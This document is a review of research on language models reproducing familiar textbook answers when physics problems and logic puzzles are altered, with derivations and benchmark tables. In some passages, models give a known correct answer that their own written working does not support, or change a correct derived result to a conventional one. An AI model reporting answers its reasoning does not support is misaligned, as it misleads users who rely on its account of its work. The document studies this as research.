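In another question, models must count the symmetry sectors of a system on a 3×3 lattice. Physicists do this in exact diagonalisation, in which they write the energy of a small system as a matrix, with a row for each configuration, and solve it without approximation. The matrix grows very quickly with the size of the system, but symmetries and conservation laws split it into independent blocks, which a computer can solve one at a time.

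For example, a lattice of nine magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, has $2^9=512$ configurations. If the opposite edges of the lattice join up, there are nine ways to shift the whole pattern, and this symmetry sorts the states into nine blocks. If the number of up spins is also conserved, each possible number has its own blocks. The configurations with zero or nine up spins look the same after any shift, so they contribute one block each. Each of the eight numbers in between contributes nine, which makes $2+8\times9=74$ blocks. A sideways magnetic field flips spins, so the number of up spins is no longer conserved and the count goes back to nine.

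On the benchmark's own 3×3 problem, some models included a conservation law that the problem had excluded. Pan and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards "a more standard problem". Their interpretation is reasonable because adding a law that the usual systems obey gives the count for a usual system, whereas an arithmetic slip could make the count too high or too low. A model could also have overlooked the exclusion or failed to work out what it implied, but even then it must have got the law from somewhere other than the problem.

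The Ising model provides a shorter example of the same error. It describes spins that prefer to point the same way as their neighbours, and in its quantum version the energy is

$$H=-J\sum_i\sigma^z_i\sigma^z_{i+1}-g\sum_i\sigma^x_i-h\sum_i\sigma^z_i.$$

The first term lowers the energy when neighbouring spins agree. The second is a transverse field, which flips spins, and the third is a longitudinal field, which favours up over down. In the canonical problem $h=0$, so flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged. When the transverse field is weak, the spins still settle into mostly up or mostly down, which breaks the symmetry between the two. A strong transverse field destroys this order. Many textbooks show that the transition in a long chain happens at $g=J$.

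A mixed-field Ising model has both a transverse field $g$ and a longitudinal field $h$, and $h$ makes up and down no longer equivalent. With 1,000 spins, $h=0.01J$ and no transverse field, the all-up state has $20J$ less energy than the all-down state. Because $h$ already breaks the symmetry between up and down, changing $g$ cannot produce a transition that breaks it. Pan and colleagues report that some language models predicted one anyway, but they give this only a single sentence and don't say how many models or attempts were involved. The error is easier to attribute to recall than the one on the 3×3 lattice, because seeing that $h$ favours one direction requires no counting and hardly any algebra.

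They suggest that technical terms in a question lead models to recall the textbook example. The active particle case also fits this explanation, since the term "active Brownian particle" was apparently enough to bring up the standard rule, even though the question called the particle "modified".

### A Monte Carlo question with the familiar answer removed

Quantum Monte Carlo methods estimate a material's properties by randomly sampling its possible configurations in proportion to their weights. For many systems of electrons, some of the weights are negative. The sign problem occurs when the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, leaving a remainder too small to distinguish from statistical noise. If the average sign of the samples is 0.01, a calculation needs roughly 10,000 times as many samples to reach the same relative precision, and the average sign typically shrinks exponentially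 as the system grows or cools.

The sign problem is the best-known reason for a quantum Monte Carlo calculation to be slow. Models often blamed it when one benchmark question asked about the efficiency of a calculation with a different bottleneck. Pan and colleagues report that some of these models identified the real bottleneck when the prompt stated that there was no sign problem.

This is the nearest thing in the paper to a control variant. The models that recovered were able to find the correct bottleneck, so their first answer can't be explained by a lack of knowledge about it, but can be explained by a strong prior for "sign problem". However, the added sentence also solved part of the problem for them. Deciding whether a system has a sign problem can be difficult, and a model that couldn't decide would have good reason to suspect the most common bottleneck. Asking in a separate conversation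 whether the system has a sign problem would help to tell these explanations apart. A model that correctly answers no there, but still names the sign problem in the original question, has the necessary knowledge and isn't using it.

### Electrons on a triangular lattice

Pan and colleagues present one more case as a failure of the models, but there are good grounds for defending the models' answer. The problem concerns a charge density wave, a regular pattern in which some sites of a crystal hold more electrons than others. The sites form a triangular lattice, in which each has six neighbours. Two electrons on the same site add an energy $U_0$, and each pair of electrons on neighbouring sites adds $U_1$. Hopping is negligible in comparison. The task is to find the lowest energy per site at half filling.

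Models answered $U_0/3+2U_1$. The key gives $U_1/2$.

We can check the models' answer by colouring the sites with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Each site then has three neighbours of each of the other two colours. Gemini 2.0 Flash put no electrons on sites of one colour, one on each site of another and two on each site of the third, for an average of one per site. A third of the sites hold two electrons, which adds $U_0/3$ to the energy per site. The only neighbours that both hold electrons are those with one and two, and each such pair adds $2U_1$. There are as many of these pairs as lattice sites, so they add $2U_1$ per site, and the model's arithmetic is right.

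The key's value fits a striped pattern, in which rows with one electron on every site alternate with empty rows. Each occupied site has two occupied neighbours, one on either side in its row. Each pair of neighbours involves two sites, so there is one pair per occupied site. Half of the sites are occupied, which gives $U_1/2$ per site. But this pattern has only half an electron per site.

The disagreement is about what "half filling" means. A site can hold two electrons of opposite spin, so a full lattice has two electrons per site and a half-filled lattice has one. *Emergent lattices with geometrical frustration in doped extended Hubbard models* (2016) uses this convention when it equates 3/4 filling with three electrons for every two sites. Gemini 2.5 Flash also used it, starting from a uniform state with one electron on each site and an energy of $3U_1$.

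Two details of the benchmark support the models' reading. The problem includes $U_0$, which would have no effect on electrons without spin because they could never share a site. Pan and colleagues also sum over spin in their formulas for a related problem with the same lattice and method.

The table gives the lowest energies for both densities. No other pattern has a lower energy, which can be shown by dividing the total energy among the lattice's small triangles and comparing the possible contents of each triangle.

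| Electrons per site | Pattern | Energy per site | Lowest when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One on every site | $3U_1$ | $U_0>3U_1$ |
| 1 | None, one and two on the three colours | $U_0/3+2U_1$ | $U_0<3U_1$ |
| 1/2 | One on every site in alternate rows | $U_1/2$ | $U_0>3U_1$ |
| 1/2 | All on one colour, with half of its sites holding two | $U_0/6$ | $U_0<3U_1$ |

The models' answer is therefore correct for one electron per site as long as $U_0$ is less than $3U_1$. Gemini 2.0 Flash left out that condition. It said its pattern had lower energy than the uniform state, but the uniform state has lower energy if $U_0$ is large. However, the problem asks about a charge density wave, and the uniform state isn't one, so the question more or less implies the missing condition.

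The table also suggests where the key's answer may have come from. When $U_0$ is very large, two electrons almost never share a site, and physicists sometimes ignore spin and treat each site as either empty or full. In that simplified model, half filling means that half of the sites are full, and $U_1/2$ is correct. An author with this model in mind could have written "half filling" without noticing that it means something else for electrons with spin.

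The exact wording of the prompt could still change the verdict, for instance if it specified half an electron per site. An early public version of the data, *Benchmark Dataset*, doesn't resolve this because it contains only two sample problems, neither about this lattice. Both samples show that a question and its answer key could be mismatched, since one asks for a Y or an N but has the formula $e^{aW}$ as its key, and the other asks for a number but has $n-1$.

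As Pan and colleagues describe the problem, either the key or the wording is at fault, and the models chose the more natural reading. They may well have recalled the three-colour pattern, which is established in the research literature. Tosatti and coworkers, for example, studied a half-filled triangular lattice with both kinds of repulsion after experiments found charge density waves on lead- and tin-coated germanium. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also derived its answer, by calculating the pattern's energy from the energies given in the question and comparing it with an alternative. A program that checked Gemini's answer against the key would have recorded a zero, the same score as for the active particle problem.

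## Physics errors that remain in the strongest models of 2026

The models that answered the flux and active-particle problems date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on problems of this kind. When they do fail, they sometimes derive the right answer and then give the familiar one at the end.

### Near-perfect scores in quantum field theory

*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents QFT-Bench, a set of 75 problems in quantum field theory, which describes particles as vibrations of fields that fill all of space. The problems range from hard graduate exercises to easy research questions. A computer algebra program checks whether a model's final formula is equivalent to the answer key. When the program can't confirm a match, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 grades the formula.

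Twelve of the 39 models in the study scored above 95%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol solved all 75 problems. Five models scored 98.7%, missing one problem each. GPT-4o, which failed the flux problem, scored 57.3%.

Liu and colleagues adapted their problems so that models could not easily find the answers in textbooks. One problem concerns a particle that interacts with $n$ kinds of fermion (the family that includes electrons), and asks how the strength $g$ of the interaction changes with energy. The answer is

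$$\beta_g=\frac{(2n+3)\,g^3}{16\pi^2}.$$

For $n=1$ this gives $5g^3/16\pi^2$, a familiar result, so a model that had only memorised the 5 would fail. Opus 5 used its memory well by deriving the general formula first and then checking it against the familiar result at $n=1$.

Other problems on the list are closer to textbook ones, such as the standard exercise of calculating the rate at which electrons and positrons scatter off each other. The benchmark also doesn't pair its problems with unaltered originals, so a score of 98.7% can't show how much the model derived and how much it remembered, though the wrong answers are more informative.

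### Strong-prior errors become rarer more slowly than conceptual ones

Opus 5 sorted the wrong answers into four classes:

- **Conceptual errors** use the wrong physics or the wrong method. GPT-5.6-Luna had to count the lines in a particle diagram and forgot that a line joining two vertices has two ends.
- **Calculation errors** use the right method but slip in carrying it out. GPT-5.6-Terra overlooked the unusual scale of a field and made the square of a particle's mass twice as large as it should be.
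- **Instruction-following errors** don't deliver what the question asked for in the form it asked for. Claude Sonnet 5 found both solutions of an equation but didn't put them in a box, as the prompt required.
- **Strong-prior errors** let a familiar result override the problem's own definitions or the model's own derivation. The test is whether the answer would have been correct if the model had kept to them.

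Liu and colleagues report each class as a share of all failures, separately for the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves of the models.

| Error class | Stronger half | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 23.4% | 47.2% |
| Calculation | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| Strong prior | 23.4% | 13.4% |
| Instruction following | 31.5% | 20.8% |

Stronger models make fewer strong-prior errors than weaker ones, although these errors are a larger share of their wrong answers. Going by the published scores, the top 20 models gave 75 wrong answers in total and the other 19 gave 464. About 18 of the stronger models' wrong answers were strong-prior errors, compared with about 62 of the weaker models'. These errors made up 1.2% of all responses from the stronger models and 4.4% from the weaker ones.

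Conceptual errors fell much faster than strong-prior errors, from about 219 to 18, so strong-prior errors make up a larger share of the remaining errors. A model with more physics knowledge will avoid most conceptual errors, but it may still use the usual sign or scale when a problem specifies a different one.

Some errors could fit more than one class. A response that gives $m^2$ when the question asks for $m$ counts as an instruction-following error, even if the model gave $m^2$ because that is the usual answer. Liu and colleagues compared Opus 5's verdicts on correctness and reasoning with those of human experts, but report no such comparison for the error classes. The shares are therefore best read as rough proportions.

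### A correct charge multiplied by e

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, makes the clearest strong-prior error in the paper. The problem concerns Noether's theorem, under which every continuous symmetry of a physical theory has a conserved quantity, called its Noether charge.

The theory in question has electric and magnetic fields $\mathbf E$ and $\mathbf B$, a coupling strength $e$ and a constant angle $\theta$. (It actually has three copies of each field, but the argument is the same for every copy.) The part of its Lagrangian that matters, the function from which the equations of motion follow, is

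$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\left(E^2-B^2\right)+\frac{\theta e^2}{8\pi^2}\,\mathbf E\cdot\mathbf B.$$

The symmetry shifts the potential $\mathbf A$, from which both fields derive, by

$$\delta\mathbf A=\frac{1}{ev}\,\mathbf D\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is another field, $v$ is its usual size and $\mathbf D$ is a kind of gradient. To find the Noether charge $N$, multiply this shift by the momentum that belongs to $\mathbf A$ and add up the result over all of space. The momentum is the derivative of $\mathcal L$ with respect to $\mathbf E$, which is $\mathbf E+\frac{\theta e^2}{8\pi^2}\mathbf B$. Hence

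$$N=\frac{1}{ev}\int\left(\mathbf E+\frac{\theta e^2}{8\pi^2}\mathbf B\right)\cdot\mathbf D\phi\;d^3x=\frac{Q}{e}+\frac{\theta e}{8\pi^2}\,g.$$

Here $Q$ and $g$ are abbreviations that the problem defines, $Q=\frac1v\int\mathbf E\cdot\mathbf D\phi\,d^3x$ and the same with $\mathbf B$ for $g$.

Kimi K3 derived exactly this formula. Then it multiplied everything by $e$, so that the first term would be the physical electric charge, and gave

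$$Q+\frac{\theta e^2}{8\pi^2}\,g$$

as its final answer.

The problem doesn't allow that step, because it specifies the shift $\delta\mathbf A$, and the Noether charge $N$ is proportional to that shift. Kimi K3's formula is the charge for the shift $\frac1v\mathbf D\phi$, which is $e$ times the one in the question, so its answer is $e$ times the correct value, or half of it when $e=1/2$. Physicists use both scales, since $Q$ is the electric charge and $Q/e$ is that charge in units of $e$.

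On the flux problem, Kimi K3 found the correct answer and then changed it, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash might have answered incorrectly even without the influence of the familiar formula. More knowledge of physics or a hint about the method would not have helped Kimi K3, but rereading the definition of $\delta\mathbf A$ before answering might have. The diagnosis is also much more certain for Kimi K3, because its response contains both the correct formula and its reason for changing it.

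A physicist who read Kimi K3's whole response would see what it had done and could undo it. But somebody who copied only the final formula into the next calculation would get a result that was wrong by a factor of $e$. Liu and colleagues mention similar cases, including a model that derived a quantity in the convention the problem specified and then flipped its sign.

### Correct answers that the working does not support

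A model can also recall the correct answer even when its derivation is wrong. Liu and colleagues found that, on average across the 39 models, 7.2% of correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them.

Opus 4.6 had to find the central charge, a number that characterises certain field theories, for a pair of fields with a parameter $\lambda$. Its last line of working simplifies to a central charge of 2, whatever the value of $\lambda$. It then referred to "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and gave the answer as

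$$-12\lambda^2+12\lambda-2,$$

which is correct. At $\lambda=2$ this equals $-26$, a famous number in string theory, while the working still gives 2. The model almost certainly knew the result and wrote it in.

While finding the determinant of a 2×2 matrix, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick calculated one entry as $28h^2+8h$ but wrote it as $8h^2+4h$, which happens to be correct. When the parameters $h$ and $c$ both equal 1, the correct determinant is 18, and the entry the model calculated would have given 126.

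Both answers earned full marks. If someone changed either problem so that the known result no longer held, a model with the same habit would still give the textbook answer, and its faulty working would not prevent the error.

To measure this, Opus 5 read each response and judged whether the written derivation supported the final answer. It was told to mark a response as unfaithful if, for instance, two mistakes cancelled out, or the tested model changed a sign to match a known result or replaced its own value with one from the literature. Typos, harmless gaps and slips that the tested model corrected did not count.

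The 7.2% may underestimate recall, because Liu and colleagues excluded responses with too little working to judge, such as a bare formula from memory. It may also overestimate recall, since two mistakes can cancel by luck, and a model may do sound work in its hidden reasoning and then write it up carelessly.

The judge, Opus 5, is also less reliable on faithfulness than on correctness. Three experts checked 60 responses, and its verdicts matched theirs 98% of the time on whether the answer was correct, but only 73% of the time on faithfulness. About 16 disagreements in 60 is a lot when the rate being measured is 7.2%. The pattern across models is probably more trustworthy than the average. Llama models had rates of roughly 20–40%, and several of the strongest models were close to zero, a gap too wide for judge error alone to explain.

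### Experts re-mark six physics benchmarks

The best models still appear to struggle with physics on some older benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues, who corrected CMT-Benchmark, also regraded five other benchmarks. Three of them, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, draw on existing exercises and exams. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts, and CritPt contains research-level challenges.

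For HLE-Physics and the three exam-based benchmarks, physics PhD students reviewed only the 250 questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol's answers had originally been marked wrong. They found that the question or answer key was faulty in 143 cases, a correct answer had been marked wrong in 95, and the model was wrong in 12. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, specialists reviewed questions regardless of how the model had answered. The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts (five for the original CritPt score).

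| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Faulty question or key | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | 61.0% | 87.2% |

The scores rose for different reasons. The main problem with PHYBench and PRISM-Physics was that marking programs failed to recognise correct answers. One program gave zero points for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt6)$ because the key had $\sqrt6P/18$, which is equal. CritPt's official keys are not public, so the specialists solved its problems themselves. GPT-5.6-Sol's answers to the 56 questions scored 82.6% against those solutions, even before anybody repaired the wording.

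On HLE-Physics, the rise comes largely from dropping questions. GPT-5.6-Sol's original 47.3% of 202 questions is about 95.5 correct answers, which would be 82% of the 116 remaining questions. Dropping the other 86 is fair if they were faulty, but the reviewers didn't always agree. In 13 cases, one reviewer blamed the question or answer key, another blamed the model, and a third review decided. If the model was at fault in all 13 and would fail those questions every time, its score would be about 71%, still far above 47.3%.

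One of the faulty answer keys in UGPhysics gives the textbook answer. The question is about a weight on a spring with friction. Textbooks teach that a certain amount of friction, called critical damping, brings the weight back to rest fastest without overshooting. The question asks whether, for some starting conditions, a weight with less friction could return to the equilibrium position sooner. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly answered yes, but the key lists the answer as no.

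The model was right, because the question has no condition about overshooting. With a mass and spring stiffness of 1 and half the critical friction, a weight pulled out to a distance of 1 and let go first passes through equilibrium after about 2.4 seconds. With critical damping, its distance after a time $t$ is $(1+t)e^{-t}$, which is still 0.30 at that moment and never reaches zero. Whoever wrote the key apparently remembered the textbook rule without its condition, so counting every mismatch with the key as a model error would have blamed the model for a human mistake.

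### The questions that GPT-5.6-Sol kept missing

After the corrections, 462 questions remained across the six benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 of them, 19 of which were in HLE-Physics. Ansari and colleagues describe the recurring mistakes but don't count them by type, so the share that involved recall is unknown.

In one example, a projectile explodes in mid-air, and the question is where the fragments land. The explosion doesn't change the path of the fragments' centre of mass as long as gravity is the only outside force. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol applied this rule to the landing points, where it doesn't hold.

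The exam-preparation site Cracku has a familiar version of the problem, from India's JEE Advanced entrance exam, in which this reasoning works. A projectile leaves the ground at 45° with a speed of $5\sqrt2$ m/s, so its horizontal and vertical speeds are both 5 m/s. With gravity at 10 m/s², it reaches its highest point after 0.5 seconds, at a height of 1.25 m and a horizontal distance of 2.5 m. There it splits into two equal halves. One half drops straight down and lands at 2.5 m, while the other continues at 10 m/s and lands at 7.5 m. The average of the two landing distances is 5 m, which is where the unbroken projectile would have landed.

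That works because both halves hit the ground at the same time, 0.5 seconds after the split. If the explosion instead pushes one half down and the other up, each at 3.75 m/s, and leaves their horizontal speed at 5 m/s, momentum is still conserved.

| | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from split to landing | 0.25 s | 1 s | |
| Landing point | 3.75 m | 7.5 m | 5.625 m |

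The average landing position is now 5.625 m instead of 5 m. The centre of mass follows the original path for the first quarter of a second, until the ground stops the first half while the second is still in the air. A solver who knew that the first half landed at 3.75 m and relied on the rule would put the second at 6.25 m, which is 1.25 m short.

Recall plausibly explains GPT-5.6-Sol's error, since the version in which the fragments land together is a standard exercise and the model assumed they did all four times. But a solver who had never seen the exercise could also forget that the fragments may land at different times.

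The error is easier to trace in another HLE-Physics question. In three of four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol carried over a minus sign from a published paper on a related quantity. The paper is correct, but the quantity in the question doesn't have that sign. The model could use software tools on this benchmark, so it may have looked the paper up instead of remembering it. If so, the error isn't strictly one of recall, but either way the model didn't check that the result applied to the quantity it was asked about.

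A third question asked for the sum of the symmetry factors of some particle diagrams. GPT-5.6-Sol found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, in every attempt, but it never gave their sum, 192. It added their reciprocals instead and got

$$\frac1{48}+\frac1{16}+\frac1{128}=\frac{35}{384}.$$

Physicists normally divide a diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor, so calculations usually need the reciprocals. Ansari and colleagues class giving the reciprocals here as answering a related question. The error looks much like Kimi K3's rescaled charge, since in both cases the model got the hard part right and then reported the more usual quantity.

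### Standard formulas outside their range

Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, systematically tested how often models use a familiar formula where it doesn't apply. They used 72 standard formulas, mostly from atmospheric science, that hold only within certain limits.

One of the formulas gives the warming effect of carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre, when its concentration rises from $C_0$ to $C$. For small increases a straight line is good enough, but large ones need a logarithm:

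$$F_{\text{line}}=5.35\,\frac{C-C_0}{C_0},\qquad F=5.35\,\ln\frac{C}{C_0}.$$

From 280 to 290 parts per million, the two formulas give 0.191 and 0.188. If the concentration doubles, they give 5.35 and 3.71.

Ran and colleagues wrote four versions of each problem. The first stays within the range where the standard formula holds, and the second goes outside it. The third adds the correct formula to the second, and the fourth adds only a warning that the standard formula fails. Across 16 set-ups of openly available models, accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower outside the range than inside. Between 32% and 69% of the wrong answers outside the range were within 2% of the value that the standard formula gives. This measure is similar to a canonical-answer rate but counts only the wrong answers.

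In the extra versions, putting the correct formula in the prompt closed most of the gap, so harder arithmetic can't have been the main cause of the drop. The warning alone recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points. It should have recovered much more if the models had simply failed to notice that the standard formula no longer applied.

The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek V4 Flash, which the study ran with extended reasoning switched off. When asked, it marked the standard formula as failing in 32% of the problems outside the range and 6% of those inside. Its wrong answers matched the formula's value about equally often whether it had rejected the formula (53%) or accepted it (52%).

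These models often couldn't produce the replacement formula, either because they had never learned it or because they couldn't recall it, which left only the familiar one. A model can therefore give the textbook answer because it lacks the knowledge or because a strong prior overrides an alternative it knows. Kimi K3 made the second kind of error, since its response already contained the better formula.

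Strong models do much better with extended reasoning. On a separate set of 46 textbook problems with a condition changed so that the standard formula fails, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 56.5% without extended reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.3%. With extended reasoning, both scored between 97% and 99%. The smaller open models benefited less reliably. On the 72 formulas, extended reasoning widened the gap between the inside and outside versions for three models with eight or nine billion parameters, perhaps because it helped with calculations they could already set up but couldn't supply a formula they lacked.

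## Famous logic puzzles with one condition changed

A model may get an altered physics problem wrong because the physics is too hard for it. Famous logic puzzles allow a cleaner test, because a small edit can make the answer obvious. If a model still gives the old, cleverer answer, the puzzle's difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

In *Misguided Attention* (2024), the GitHub user cpldcpu collected slight variations on well-known riddles, paradoxes and thought experiments. One is a trolley problem in which the five people on the main track are already dead, so pulling the lever would only kill the living person on the other track. The same year, Sean Williams and James Huckle published 30 easy problems that language models got wrong, 12 of them logic puzzles.

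Two larger studies followed in 2025. Malek and colleagues made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with minimal edits. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote 149 variants of 25 puzzles and tested them on eleven models released by May 2025.

### Ants, lions and chameleons

Three ants stand at the corners of a triangle. Each picks a direction at random and walks along the edges. What is the probability that two of them collide? Each ant has two choices, which makes eight equally likely patterns. The ants avoid a collision only if all three walk in the same direction, which happens in two of the eight patterns, so the textbook answer is 3/4.

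In the altered version by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". They follow each other round the triangle and never meet, so the probability is 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. Their mistake came in the first step, where they gave each ant two possible directions, and the rest of the calculation is correct for the original puzzle. One response even explained that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", so that model had the new wording in view and replaced it. (The phrase does look like a misprint, which weakens this puzzle as evidence of recall.)

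The three models also failed a puzzle about a condemned man who must choose between three deadly rooms. In the familiar version, one room holds lions that haven't eaten for three years, and it is the safest because the lions are dead. The variant changes three years to three days. All three models still chose the room with the lions, falsely claiming that three days without food would leave the lions dead or too weak to attack.

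The answer key for this variant is odd, though, because it lists the room with the raging fires as the safest, on the grounds that the fires are now in a fireplace. Fascendini and colleagues altered the same riddle more cleanly by putting nothing behind the first door.

A puzzle from Malek and colleagues shows that a model can also recall the wrong method and still get the right answer. An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

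The chameleons can't all become one colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. When the counts are divided by 3, the remainders start as 1, 0 and 2. Subtracting 1 and adding 2 have the same effect on a remainder, so the three remainders stay different from each other. But if all 45 chameleons were one colour, the counts would be 45, 0 and 0, and all three remainders would be 0.

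The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can now meet a different yellow one, and after these 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon.

OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes but never mentioned these meetings. It adapted the remainder argument, using the remainder when $P+2Y$ is divided by 3, where $P$ and $Y$ are the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons. No meeting changes this remainder. It is 0 at the start, and all-maroon is the only single-colour ending that also gives 0, so o1 concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon.

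A remainder of 0 doesn't prove that the chameleons can all become maroon, because this kind of argument can only rule endings out. If the island had three purple chameleons and no others, the remainder would also be 0, but they would all stay purple because chameleons change colour only when two of different colours meet.

### Accuracy on the 149 variants

The table gives the results from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues. The last column shows how the open models did with a stricter prompt.

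| Model | Correct on variants | With stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% | |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% | |
| Phi 4 | 32.2% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.5% | |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1% | 27.5% |

The paper says that the leading models were nearly perfect on the 25 original puzzles, but it doesn't give each model's score. It also says that people did much better than models on the variants, without any figures for human solvers. (The "human" accuracy in its charts is the accuracy of the models' answers as marked by people.)

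For each company, the paper compares a "thinking" model, which reasons at length before it answers, with a non-thinking one. OpenAI's o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. The difference was smaller at Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 variants that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, but failed on 25 that the older model solved. Each comparison is between two different models, so thinking may not explain the whole gain.

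Small differences in the table mean little. Even if the 149 puzzles were unrelated, a score near 60% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. But the benchmark has about six variants of each puzzle, and a model that recalls the old answer to one may well recall it for the others. If a model always got either all the variants of a puzzle right or all of them wrong, the margin would be about 19 points.

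### Error labels that do not identify recall

To find out where the reasoning went wrong, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues divided 50 responses from the five open models into steps, and split each step into a premise and a conclusion. Between 46% and 51% of the steps were sound. Another 25–35% reached a wrong conclusion. In fewer than 6%, a wrong premise led to a right conclusion. Most of the remaining steps only restated something.

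They also sorted the faulty premises by type.

| Fault in the premise | Share |
|---|---|
| Too little evidence for the conclusion | 24–27% |
| Unsupported assumption | 21–23% |
| Misrepresents the puzzle's text | 18–22% |
| Carries over an earlier error | 17–20% |
| Wrongly derived assumption | 13–15% |

A system based on GPT-4o assigned the labels and agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other about 91% of the time, so most of the disagreement comes from the system. With labels this noisy, the small differences between the five models are not informative.

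A bigger limitation is that none of the labels identifies recall. The claim that lions die after three days without food counts as an unsupported assumption whether the model took it from the riddle or knows little about lions. The paper concludes that phantom recall and needless elaboration dominate the errors, and its examples make that plausible, but it doesn't report how often models gave the original puzzle's answer. Some wrong answers clearly differ from the original one. In one variant of the puzzle about measuring four litres with jugs, a jug already contains four litres, so no pouring is needed. A model answered "1", which is wrong but isn't the original answer either, because the original puzzle takes several pours.

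### Mirror-image versions

Some variants have several defensible answers. In a well-known riddle, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and without getting wet, because the river is frozen. In the variant, the day is hot and it is raining heavily, yet the dog's fur stays dry. In the answer key, the dog is bald, but a solver could think of other explanations.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants as "mirror-image" versions with a limited set of answers. In the mirror-image version of the dog riddle, the model has to choose whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. This removes the other explanations and makes a wrong choice much more informative, since "frozen" is the canonical answer.

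But a mirror-image version also shows the model the correct answer. The model only has to recognise that rivers don't freeze on hot days, rather than come up with a bald dog itself, and a random guess is right half the time. The annotators also tested each rewording on language models and revised it if the responses were ambiguous, which could favour versions that are easy for models. The paper gives no separate scores for the mirror-image set, so we can't tell how many failures the extra structure would have prevented.

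### Retelling the puzzle as a different story

Malek and colleagues retold 64 of their altered puzzles as control variants, which are better suited to showing whether a model fails because it recalls the original answer or because it can't solve the puzzle. In one, the chameleons of the original became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team.

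| Model | Original | Altered | Altered and retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did better on the retold version, so the familiar wording caused some of the errors, though only a minority on this measure. Retelling the puzzles reduced o1's error rate from 50% to 41%. GPT-4o still failed nearly half of the retold puzzles, although the answers were supposed to be obvious.

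Human markers who read the responses arrived at a very different estimate. They checked the responses to all 97 altered puzzles for steps or assumptions that belonged to the original versions. Of o1's 39 wrong answers, 32 contained such material, and 22 reproduced the original solution almost exactly. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36 wrong answers, 30 contained such material, and 20 were near-copies of the original solution.

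Comparing scores probably underestimates recall, because a model may still recognise the chameleon puzzle when it is retold with football fans. Counting responses that contain leftovers from the original probably overestimates it, since such a response can fail for another reason. The near-copies are the strongest evidence, and they make up a little over half of the wrong answers from both o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

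### Altered riddles in 2026

By 2026 the best model did well on altered riddles, but other leading models still did badly. The table shows results from Fascendini and colleagues, who gave each model their 30 pairs of riddles ten times. The last column shows the share of the original riddles that each model could recite almost word for word when given the opening.

| | Original | Altered | Recited |
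|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could recite the same number of riddles, but their scores on the altered versions differed by more than 50 points. Memorizing a riddle therefore doesn't force a model to give the original answer. Gemini looked for a trick in about 3% of its responses to altered riddles, compared with 78% for Claude.

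The human participants were 100 adults at Princeton University, who each solved six puzzles on paper. They missed about a fifth of the altered riddles, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Across the nine models tested, 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles involved a trick interpretation that the riddle didn't need. A model can also invent a new trick, so the canonical-answer rate must be lower.

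The models had extended reasoning switched off and had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so they had little room to notice a changed condition. Their scores would probably be higher with more reasoning, as they were for the physics formulas.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, on unaltered puzzles written by people. Of the 75 riddles that all nine models attempted without technical errors, 72 were solved by at least one model, so riddles are largely solved, at least in their original form.

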